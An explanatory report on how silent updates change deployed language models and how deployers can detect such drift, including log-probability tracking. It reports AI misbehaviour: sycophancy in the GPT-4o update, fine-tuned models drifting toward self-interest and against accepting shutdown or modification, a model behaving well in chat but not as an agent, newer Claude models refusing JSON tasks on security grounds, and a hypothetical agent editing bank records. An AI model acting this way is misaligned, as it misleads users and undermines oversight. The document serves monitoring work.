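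An update can also repair a program by accident. One of the eight tasks used an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia and was built with LangChain, a popular software kit. The agent matched the correct answer on 1.2% of questions with the March version of GPT-4 and on 37.8% with the June version. In one example, the March model found the right answer but did not put it in the format the agent's software required, so the user got an error message. With GPT-3.5, the same agent's score fell almost nine percentage points between March and June.

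Testing one instruction at a time missed some changes between versions. GPT-4's success at adding a comma to each word, removing quotation marks or capitalising letters changed by no more than four points. When Chen and colleagues asked for the commas and the removal of quotation marks together, success dropped by 24 points between versions. An invoice agent's prompt will typically contain many more than two instructions.

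### Drift and regressions

To compare results like these, one needs a measure that does not depend on whether the new answers are better. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define drift between consecutive versions *t* and *t* + 1 of a system as the probability that they give different outcomes on the same request:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request drawn from those the deployment receives, and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* gives, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. If *D* is 3% for the invoice company, three invoices in a hundred would have a different outcome after the update. Abbas and colleagues stress that drift above zero is not necessarily a failure, since the new outcome may be better. They also warn that the measure misses changes within one type of outcome. If the old version pays an invoice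 correctly and the new one pays ten times the amount, both outcomes are "pay". The company can detect such changes by including the amount and the bank account in the outcome.

Ordinary randomness will make even an unchanged model disagree with itself sometimes. If *D*(M, J) is the probability that one answer from the March version differs from one answer from the June version, and *D*(M, M) and *D*(J, J) are the probabilities that two answers from the same version differ, then

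*D*(M, J) − ½[*D*(M, M) + *D*(J, J)] = ½ × the average over *x* of Σ [*P*_March(*y* | *x*) − *P*_June(*y* | *x*)]²

where the sum runs over all possible answers *y*. The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it is zero only when the two versions have the same distribution of answers and positive otherwise. On the opinion polls, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice and found that March disagreed with itself on 2.8% of questions and June on 7.0%. Randomness therefore accounts for about 5 of the 27 points, leaving 22 points of drift. GPT-3.5 answered almost every question in both months, so its response rate gave no sign of this.

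Accuracy can hide changes in the same way. Let *r* be the share of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, which are the regressions, and let *f* be the share that the new version fixes. Then

new accuracy = old accuracy − *r* + *f*

and a comparison of two accuracies reveals only the difference between *f* and *r*. Suppose that both versions handle 90% of the company's two thousand test invoices correctly. Each makes 200 mistakes. These may be the same 200 invoices, in which case nothing has changed, or 200 entirely different ones. In the second case the versions differ in correctness on 400 invoices, or 20% of the total, and half of those are regressions. Even an update that raises accuracy from 90% to 95% can introduce regressions on 5% of invoices, if it fixes all the old mistakes and makes new ones. The risk shrinks as models improve, since two versions that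 are both 99% accurate can differ in correctness on at most 2% of cases.

On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. At least 4.2% of its answers must therefore have gone from right to wrong, and the figure could be as high as 8.2% if another 4.0% went from wrong to right. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed, so as many as 14% may have gone from right to wrong. Some of these changes will have been random, and others will have replaced one wrong answer with another.

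Regressions usually cause a deployer more trouble than the old mistakes that remain. The company has had since March to learn which invoices its agents get wrong and to send those to a clerk, but it has made no such arrangement for the new mistakes.

### Seven Claude versions

In April 2026, *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li) found that output format was still a weak point. To try out a framework for testing updates, the researchers gave 25 prompts to seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 to Opus 4.6. The prompts asked for authentication code, data validation and structured output such as JSON, and each stated requirements for the answer. The researchers ran each prompt three to five times by hand through Claude's web interface.

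Authentication code and database query functions stayed stable across versions, while output on the JSON tasks varied more. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of metadata, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt specified Python, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing a list of items. When a prompt left out some data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway, whereas three newer models returned empty JSON and cited security concerns. The more cautious response may well be better, but a program that expects a filled-in record has to be able to handle it.

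The trial by Chishti and colleagues is weak evidence about how often updates cause problems. They call it exploratory and describe individual failures without giving failure rates. Some of their comparisons are between a small model and a large one, which is closer to replacing a model than updating it. The web interface also adds instructions and settings that API customers would not get.

Chishti and colleagues report that a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, although the model name had not changed. They took this as a sign of a silent change in Anthropic's infrastructure. That is possible, since faults at Anthropic in August 2025 affected up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at one point, according to the figure they cite. But they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so ordinary randomness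 could explain a single failure just as well. They also mistakenly say that GPT-4's fall from 52% to 10% on code happened "without any version change". Chen and colleagues, who measured the fall, compared two separate snapshots.

### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence that a model changed while its name stayed the same. The study examined whether chatbots encourage delusions and conspiracy theories. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who opened with a claim, for example that events revolve around them, and the conversation continued for 20 turns. Graders counted instances of four harmful behaviours, including flattery and treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, including disagreement and advice to seek help. They weighted each instance from 1 to 3 for strength.

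In early October 2025 the team ran 14 such conversations through OpenAI's API with the model name `gpt-5-chat-latest`. The team compared these with conversations recorded in mid-August from the same 14 openings by SpiralBench, the benchmark it had adapted. GPT-5 graded both sets. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by roughly ten to one in August, while helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar factor in October. An older model, GPT-4o, gave about the same results both times, so a difference in how the two sets of tests were run is unlikely to have caused the reversal.

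The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. Two research assistants also graded the October conversations, giving average scores of 5.05 for helpful behaviour and 1.95 for harmful behaviour, a ratio of only about 2.6 to one. They agreed with each other only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 on these combined scores.

An update that OpenAI had announced probably explains the result. The company's *Model Release Notes* record that on 3 October it began releasing a version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, meant to calm distressed users and direct them to help. The name `gpt-5-chat-latest` was an alias for whichever snapshot ChatGPT was using. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, compared the 15 August and 3 October versions on deliberately difficult prompts. The share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policies rose from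 27.3% to 92.6% for conversations involving delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% for those involving unhealthy emotional dependence. Other changes were small, and some were for the worse. Compliance on extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, and accuracy on a set of short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%.

Kirgis and colleagues concluded that safety testing is "practically for naught" if a model can change so much while its version stays the same. Their result supports a narrower claim, because only the model's name stayed the same. The version changed, and a customer who had pinned a snapshot would not have been moved to the new one. Most people would also welcome this change. Still, anyone who had tested the alias in August had results that were badly wrong by October, and OpenAI did not publish its measurements until more than three weeks after the update began.

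OpenAI still changes the models behind such names. According to its *Changelog*, the company introduced the alias `chat-latest` on 5 May 2026 and had moved it to newer snapshots three times by 6 August. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. Deployers who follow that advice should not encounter this kind of reversal, but a company that wants its agent to behave like ChatGPT has a reason to use `chat-latest` anyway.

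Kirgis and colleagues also found large differences between ChatGPT's web interface and the API. GPT-4o scored 12.70 for harmful behaviour through the API and 7.40 in the chat interface, although OpenAI offers the API name for evaluating the chat model. Deployers may therefore learn little from published tests of a chatbot about how the same model behaves inside an agent.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

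Developers can also miss a change in behaviour, even though they have far better access to their models than customers do. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the effect, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

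OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the increase in sycophancy to an update that combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the problem because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

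The new version did well on most of OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some staff who tested it by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so no measurements supported their impression, and OpenAI released the version. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

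OpenAI expected the effect to be subtle and did not actively announce the update. Its release notes for 25 April list better timing in saving memories and stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, which would not have led a customer to test for flattery. The company has not published a measurement of how much more sycophantic the model became, so the size of this change cannot be compared with the others. The case does show that a model can have good average results before release and still have a serious fault in something the developer did not measure.

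Monitoring worked better in another case. In early June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it because automated tools had detected a rise in flagged content. OpenAI had intended the update only to improve the length of the model's answers.

### Changes in values, and the effect of reasoning

An overall score can miss a change in a model's values, just as average accuracy can miss regressions. Kaplan (2026) tested this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* by fine-tuning two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to cause drift, and then asking them questions on unrelated subjects. In a preliminary run across seven aspects of behaviour, the overall score did not move, but there were clear shifts in whether the model turned down chances to gain resources or power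 for itself and whether it accepted being stopped or modified. Because these two aspects could have stood out by chance, Kaplan tested them again with new questions, and the shift towards self-interest reappeared.

One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share of the training data reached 90%. Its answers got steadily worse as that share grew when reasoning was off. The fine-tuning had therefore changed the model at lower shares too, but reasoning kept most of the change out of its answers.

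Kaplan used small models and chose training data likely to cause harm, so his experiment does not show how much developers' updates change models' values. He reviews earlier studies of deployed models, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Kirgis and colleagues, and notes that none states how small a change its method could detect. He asked his own questions in chat format, and results from chat may not carry over to agents. He cites a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which further safety training made a misbehaving model look well behaved in chat, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

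The finding about reasoning matters to deployers because developers adjust how long their models reason, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in March 2026. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in ChatGPT and mistakenly also lowered a setting meant for longer reasoning, which it restored on 4 February. If Kaplan's result holds for larger models, shortening the reasoning could expose a change from an earlier update that the deployer's tests, run with more reasoning, had missed.

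## How an unannounced change can be detected

A deployer that rents a model can look for unannounced changes only by sending requests and studying the answers. It may want to know whether anything has changed, what has changed, and whether the change matters for its work. Each question needs different evidence, and the cheapest methods show only whether something has changed.

### Random variation in an unchanged model

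Asking the same question twice and comparing the answers does not settle even that. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token it knows, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

*P*(token *i*) = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *T* is the temperature. The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. When the temperature is near zero, it almost always draws the token with the highest score, and at higher temperatures it draws the others more often.

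Suppose developer A's model reads a smudged amount as €1,100 nine times in ten and as €1,700 otherwise. Two readings of the same invoice will then disagree 18% of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. If an update makes the €1,700 reading three times as likely, an old answer and a new one will still agree 66% of the time. If the company compares only one old answer with one new one, it can therefore infer a change that didn't happen or miss one that did.

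Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all variation in a model's answers. A server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, slightly affects the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different chips. As a result, the model's scores for possible next tokens fluctuate, and when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny fluctuation can decide which one the model writes and change the rest of the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that the probabilities for the first token of its answer kept moving around their averages.

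### Testing whether two distributions are equal

The useful comparison is between distributions of answers, which *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) frames as a standard statistical problem. The hypothesis is that the service's answers to the test prompts have the same distribution today as those of a reference, such as the same service in March. The tester collects answers from both and rejects the hypothesis if they differ by more than chance would explain. At a 5% significance level, the test raises a false alarm on 5% of unchanged models. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference.

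For short answers, the tester could measure how much more often answers differ between the two versions than within one version, as with GPT-3.5's answers to opinion polls. Long answers almost never match exactly, even when they come from the same model, so this comparison would need a very large sample. Gao and colleagues instead counted the positions at which two answers had the same token. If answers from March and June match at fewer positions than answers from the same month do, the distribution of answers has probably changed.

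"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" describes a statistical test that compares a sample of an API's outputs with a sample from the reference model. The test was tried on five open models, using 25 unfinished Wikipedia paragraphs as prompts and an average of ten completions of each. It had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models altered to leave a hidden watermark in their text, but was much weaker at detecting a reduction from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. The paper also reports tests of 31 commercial endpoints (each a single model served by a single provider) in the summer of 2024. Of these, 11 did not match the Llama weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

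Later results were less encouraging. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test's power to detect quantized versions of a smaller model stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, little better than raising alarms at random. It also reports large distances between copies of the same model running on different serving software, which can cause false alarms. A deployer can partly avoid this problem by comparing a service's current outputs with its earlier ones, because the reference then reflects the provider's software.

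### Log probability tracking

Some APIs return more than the chosen token. They also give the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens, which carry much more information than the one token the software happened to draw. Chauvin and colleagues used them in a test with five steps:

1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token of output with its log probabilities. Do this *N* times in each of the two periods to be compared.
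2. List every token that appears in any response. If a response lacks one of them, fill the gap with the lowest value in that response, since the missing token cannot have been more likely than that.
3. Average each token's log probability over each period, giving *a*ᵢ for the first period and *b*ᵢ for the second.
4. Compute the average difference over all *n* tokens: *S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.
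5. Pool the responses, split them at random into two groups of *N*, and compute *S* again. Repeat this many times. The share of random splits that give an *S* at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

Suppose only two tokens appear, with average log probabilities of −0.10 and −2.40 in March and −0.15 and −2.00 in June. Then *S* is half of 0.05 + 0.40, or 0.225. If the random splits often produce an *S* this large, the difference is ordinary noise, but if only one split in a thousand does, the service has very probably changed.

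A one-letter prompt can reveal a change in how a model processes invoices, because further training or quantization typically alters all of the model's weights and so also shifts its output probabilities for unrelated prompts. The longest prompt that Chauvin and colleagues tried, at 33 tokens, did only about 1% better than the shortest.

The comparison used 58 altered versions of each of five open models, made by fine-tuning the model, adding noise to its weights or deleting some of them. The table lists each method's AUC, the probability that it gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one. Guessing would score 0.5. The benchmark consisted of 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra, and the costs were calculated using GPT-4.1's prices.

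| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of a year of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Benchmark questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The top two intervals overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probability tracking over benchmark questions is its price. It was also more sensitive, reliably detecting the removal of about one weight in a thousand, compared with one in sixteen for the benchmark and one in two for model equality testing. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and changes the model far less per step. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the much larger models that most deployers rent.

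Some changes would leave the first token after "x" untouched. Chauvin and colleagues mention a provider that shortens answers at busy times. A safety classifier that reacts only to certain content could be another, and so could the changes Anthropic made to Claude Code in the spring of 2026, which never reached the API. Faults that affect few requests are also hard to detect. If a fraction π of requests goes to a faulty server, the distribution the customer sees is

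(1 − π) × normal distribution + π × faulty distribution

and at π = 1% it has moved only a hundredth of the way.

### What four months of monitoring found

The method is cheap enough that Chauvin and colleagues ran it every hour on 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Over a combined 42.8 years of observation, this was an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

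| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven providers of open-weight models | 152 | 31.5 | 34 | 1.1 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 189 | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, where Chauvin and colleagues thought users might reasonably expect more stability. Providers of open-weight models accounted for 74% of the observation time, so about 27 of the changes would have affected these models even if all endpoints changed at the same rate. The published weights stay fixed, but a host can still change the precision, software or hardware.

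OpenAI's record is good, but it does not show that its models never change. If changes arrive at random at a rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in 6.9 years is e^(−6.9λ). This falls to 5% when

λ = ln 20 / 6.9 ≈ 0.43

so at 95% confidence the data still allow about 0.43 changes a year, or one per endpoint every 2.3 years. They do make it unlikely that OpenAI's endpoints change as often as the average one, since a rate of 0.86 would have produced no changes only 0.3% of the time. Both calculations treat the 19 endpoints as independent. If OpenAI updates shared software for all of them at once, the evidence amounts to little more than one endpoint watched for a few months, and it would allow several changes a year.

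The count also depends on a very high alarm threshold. Chauvin and colleagues compared 24 hourly readings with the next 24, and reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. With an ordinary 5% test, hourly comparisons over 42.8 years would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. But an *S* of 1.0 is a large shift, in which the listed tokens typically became about 2.7 times more or less likely. The field study therefore does not measure how often providers make the small changes that the method could detect in the laboratory. It could also have missed a change introduced gradually over several weeks.

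Chauvin and colleagues could not check the 37 alarms against a list of real changes, because no such list exists. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. One alarm probably came from a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text, since the probabilities had stayed the same. Two others were for free endpoints whose paid versions also triggered alarms, so there may have been only 35 separate events.

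Other monitoring projects have had a few alarms confirmed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) reports lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a redirect listed in Together AI's public changelog, from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah et al., 2026) describes a December 2025 alarm about the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. These two confirmations show that such methods can detect real events, but not what share of all alarms is real.

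### Services that do not return log probabilities

Most services do not offer the data that log probability tracking needs. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities, and OpenAI's own API does not provide them for GPT-5. A provider can also obstruct the method unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test more expensive.

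The 2026 paper on token-efficient detection offers a substitute that uses only the model's answers to "border inputs", prompts for which two first tokens are almost tied. At zero temperature, an unchanged model switches between the two tokens, but even a slight change in the weights tends to break the tie, so one token stops appearing. To find border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues sent short random prompts three times each and kept those that got more than one answer. They found some on 78% of 131 endpoints. In laboratory tests, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while a version of model equality testing reached 0.88 for $67.

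This method also has gaps. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first visible word came too late. It also works best at the lowest temperature, and the API version Anthropic released in October 2026 no longer lets customers set the temperature. Another option is to ask a model many times to pick a letter, number or colour from a list, since models have stable and distinctive preferences. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, could usually tell 16 models apart this way with 250 requests. Those requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced.

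### Evasion and terms of service

A provider could hide a change by recognising the test requests and sending them to the old model. A lone "x" arriving every hour would be easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues think most providers would not risk it, because getting caught would damage their reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That seems right for a large developer, which has little to gain from deceiving its customers about a routine change.

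Resellers have a stronger motive, since they can charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. A deployer can make evasion harder by testing with ordinary work, such as old invoices with the names changed, but each of these requests costs far more than a single-letter one.

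Terms of service can also limit testing. Cohere's outright ban is the only benchmarking restriction Abraham and Bucknall found that seems likely to affect a deployer testing its own suppliers. Developers' terms also forbid reselling access, which affects researchers who study resellers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their purchases may have broken those terms.

### The GPT-4o effect that vanished in June 2026

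A test can detect a change without identifying its cause. Miao and colleagues found that altered settings, such as a different system prompt, could trigger their test even when the model was the same, and concluded that answers alone cannot distinguish a new model from added tools or other changes around the old one. At some endpoints, it is unclear whether a distinct change occurred at all. Leshin and colleagues found that nearly every reading of one host's Kimi K2 endpoint in November 2025 differed enough from the previous one to count as a change, while the developer's own endpoint stayed stable.

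One researcher nevertheless inferred a silent update to a pinned OpenAI snapshot from a change in results. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, studied an agent that chose among 11 ways of prompting a model, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or for analogies. GPT-4o judged each result against a baseline answer. The agent then raised the weight of the strategy it had used if it won and lowered it if it lost. Liu wanted to know how far training on one kind of task, A, affected the strategies the agent later preferred on another kind, B, and measured this as

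γ = ‖*w*(A→B) − *w*(B)‖ / ‖*w*(B)‖

where *w*(B) is the list of weights after training on B alone and *w*(A→B) is the list after training on A and then B. In May 2026, γ averaged 1.18 over eight runs when the agent went from text to visual tasks, and it was never below 0.73. In June, Liu repeated the eight runs with the same snapshot name, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, and γ was exactly zero in all of them. Liu called a silent model update "the only plausible explanation".

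Liu reports checking that the protocol and the endpoint's name were the same as in May, but reports no test that would exclude a fault in the code, such as running the June code on judgements saved from May. Liu also accessed GPT-4o through a reseller, api2d, rather than through OpenAI. The p-value (below 0.0001) rules out chance as the reason for the difference between the two months, but the difference could still come from a software fault or from the reseller substituting another model.

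The zeros look like a fault. The agent picks its strategies at random, so two training runs should end with slightly different weights even if the judge has no preferences. A γ of exactly zero requires identical weights, as would happen if the weights had never moved, for example because the judge's replies were empty or in a form the code could not read. In another experiment in the same paper, GPT-4o produced uniform weights and zero accuracy, and Liu discarded that result as a data artefact. Exact zeros also appeared in 97% of the runs in which a DeepSeek model judged its own answers. An update by OpenAI could have made the replies unreadable, much as GPT-4's new capital letters would have done in 2023, so a silent change is one of several possible causes.

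The effect returned on 27 June, when Liu reran the experiment with the same snapshot name through a second reseller, DMXAPI, and γ averaged about 1 or more. If OpenAI had permanently changed the snapshot, the effect should have been absent there too. Liu's explanation therefore requires OpenAI to have changed the model and then reversed the change within weeks, or to have served different versions to the two resellers. A temporary fault at api2d or in the code would be a simpler explanation. The paper lists the DMXAPI run as a completed replication on the official API, but its limitations section states that Liu did not attempt one.

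Other evidence does not establish the cause. The audit by Zhang and colleagues makes substitution by a reseller plausible, but they masked the resellers' names, so api2d may not have been one of them. Chauvin and colleagues saw no change in the same snapshot on OpenAI's API between June and December 2025, but their published record ends about five months before Liu's first runs and so cannot show whether the snapshot changed in 2026. A few requests to OpenAI's own API in June, together with the judge's raw replies, would probably have identified the cause. The invoice company should keep its agents' raw answers for the same reason.

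### Whether a change matters to the deployment

A test that can detect one step of fine-tuning will also detect many changes that don't affect invoices. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with differences in accuracy on a set of programming problems and found only a moderate relationship (*R*² = 0.39). Some pairs of endpoints gave very different answers but were about equally accurate, often because both were nearly always wrong.

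For an agent, comparing actions makes more sense than comparing wording. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a test that gives a model standard situations and records which tool it chooses in each. Since there are few possible choices, exact matches are common, and the test can detect any difference in how often the model picks each tool if the sample is large enough. The invoice company could apply this to developer C's model by counting how often it pays, holds or refers the same invoices. The drift measure proposed by Abbas and colleagues then identifies the invoices whose outcome changed, which a clerk can inspect.

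Changes in a model's values are harder to measure, because the answers vary and another model usually has to grade them. Kaplan designed his instrument for this purpose. It has 30 questions on each of two dispositions, self-interest and acceptance of oversight, with each question in six wordings, and 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. He also ran a null test, in which every model answered everything twice and he compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. Any difference between the sets is noise, since the model is the same. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance.

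The null test makes it possible to state what the instrument would miss. The smallest change that a 5% test detects 80% of the time is

(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

For self-interest, this was about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. Halving it would take four times as many questions. A better grader would help little, because most of the noise came from the models' own randomness. When Kaplan found no change, he reported the largest change still consistent with the data. For example, one fine-tuned model, tested with reasoning on, was within 3 points of its comparison model. Readings from different servers running the same model also differed by up to about 3 points, so small differences between sessions are weak evidence of a change.

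The invoice company can run its own null test by sending its two thousand test invoices through the agents twice in the same week. If the agents get 2% of them wrong, the same formula implies that a later run would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 3.4%, but would usually miss a rise to 2.5%. This calculation treats the earlier and later runs as independent samples. Comparing the results invoice by invoice would detect smaller rises if the old and new versions tend to fail on the same invoices.

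## How a change in one agent affects the others

When developer A replaces its model, the models from B and C stay the same. If the company sent its checking and payment agents the prompts it used in March, their answers would have the same distribution as before, and no detection method would have anything to find. But the two agents may still behave differently at work, because A's model writes part of what they read. Let *Q*(*x*) be the probability that the checking agent receives input *x*, and *h*(*x*) the probability that it makes a mistake on that input. Its overall rate of mistakes is

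Σ *Q*(*x*) *h*(*x*)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. The update to A's model changes *Q* and leaves *h* alone, so the checker can get worse at its job without having changed.

### Asynchronous evolution

Jacques Leplat, a French psychologist who studied accidents at work, used the term asynchronous evolution for this kind of mismatch, in which one part of a system changes without the matching changes elsewhere. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adopted the term in her theory of accidents. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she points out that engineers may carefully design a change to one part and still neglect its effects on the others. She also applies the term to cases in which a part deteriorates without anyone deciding to change it.

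One of her examples is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in June 1996. Its designers had reused the Ariane 4 software that tracked the rocket's position and motion. Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory and built up horizontal speed much faster, so a number in the software grew too large for the space reserved for it. The unit running the software shut down, and so did its backup, which ran the same software. The official inquiry found that the main computer then treated a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to one side.

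The tracking software worked as it had on Ariane 4, and it would have passed any test based on Ariane 4's trajectory. The invoice company's checker is in a similar position after A's update. But a single programme controlled both the new rocket and its software, so the engineers could have repeated the tests with the new trajectory, whereas the invoice company may not know about the update.

### Routes from one agent to the next

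A new output format is easiest to notice when ordinary software reads the output, because the software usually fails. This happened when GPT-4 began to put backquotes around its code. Another language model can often read an unfamiliar format correctly, but it can also misread one. Suppose A's old model wrote a due date of 4 July as 2026-07-04, and its new model writes it as 04/07/2026. The payment agent may read the new version as 7 April and treat the invoice as months overdue.

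The format can also stay the same while the meaning changes. If A's old model wrote "probably €1,100" when a scan was smudged, the company may have told the checker to look at the original whenever a reading was marked as doubtful. A new model that just writes "€1,100" removes that signal, even if it reads smudged scans better. Numerical confidence scores can change meaning too. The company might send every invoice with a score below 0.8 to a clerk because, in March, readings with higher scores were almost always right. The new model's scores may not relate to its accuracy in the same way.

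An update can cause trouble by making a model refuse more often or less often. If a model refuses by returning an empty record, as some newer Claude models did, the checker that receives it might report a missing invoice, or it might find no discrepancy and approve the payment. If A's new model refuses less often, it may pass on invoices that the old model rejected. The old model may have rejected every invoice containing a hidden instruction, such as a line telling any AI that reads it to skip the purchase order. The March test would then not have shown how the other two agents respond to such a line.

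Agents also affect each other through the tools they share. A new extraction model might look up each supplier three times instead of once, using up the company's quota for the supplier database before the checker can query it. Worse, it might change a supplier's bank details in the database to match the invoice instead of reporting the difference. The checker would then find that the invoice matches the altered entry.

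Meta's Gaia2 benchmark, which consists of tasks on a simulated smartphone, provides some evidence of how much such disturbances matter. *ARE* (Andrews, Benhalloum et al., 2025) describes one group of tasks in which the researchers altered the tools' descriptions and the inputs they accept, made tools fail one time in ten, and added ten irrelevant events a minute. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 27.7% of these tasks, compared with an average of 37.6% across the five groups they were adapted from. The comparison is rough because the researchers adapted only a sample of each group, and it does not separate the effect of altered tools from that of the other disturbances.

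Timing matters whenever one agent acts because another has not replied. Suppose the payment agent pays an invoice if the checker raises no objection within ten minutes. If the checker's new model reasons for longer, some objections will arrive after the invoice is paid. Gaia2 includes tasks with such deadlines, such as messaging some colleagues and ordering a cab if none of them replies within three minutes. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting solved none of these tasks when the simulated clock ran while it was thinking. When Andrews and colleagues counted every action as one second, however long the model took, it solved 34.4%. Claude 4 Sonnet rose from about 8% to 26.7%. Like the result on altered tools, each of these figures comes from a single model in a changing environment, not several agents working together.

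In many deployments, the agents add their messages to one conversation that every later agent reads. This exposes later agents to changes in length and style as well. A model that writes longer messages can push the company's instructions far back in the conversation, or past the next model's input limit. A model may also be swayed by what it reads. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *TeamTR* that agents trained in a shared conversation often learn to agree with their teammates whether or not the teammates are right. A checker with that habit is less likely to catch the extractor's errors when the extractor argues for them persuasively.

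### A better extractor and a worse result

A calculation with invented numbers shows how an improvement in one agent can make the whole deployment worse. Suppose A's old model makes an error on 10% of invoices and the checker catches 90% of those errors. A's new model makes an error on only 6% of invoices, but it sounds surer of its readings, and the checker catches only half of its errors. For two thousand invoices, the results are:

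| | Old extractor | New extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices with an error | 200 (10%) | 120 (6%) |
| Errors the checker catches | 180 | 60 |
| Errors that slip through | 20 (1%) | 60 (3%) |

The extractor makes 40% fewer errors, but three times as many reach the payment agent.

In general, if *e* is the share of invoices with an error and *c* is the share of errors that the checker catches, the share that slips through is

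*s* = *e*(1 − *c*)

With *e* at 6%, the update lowers the company's rate of uncaught errors only if *c* is above 1 − 0.01/0.06, or about 83%. If the checker had kept its old catch rate of 90%, it would have missed only 12 errors, and the update would have cut the rate from 1% to 0.6%.

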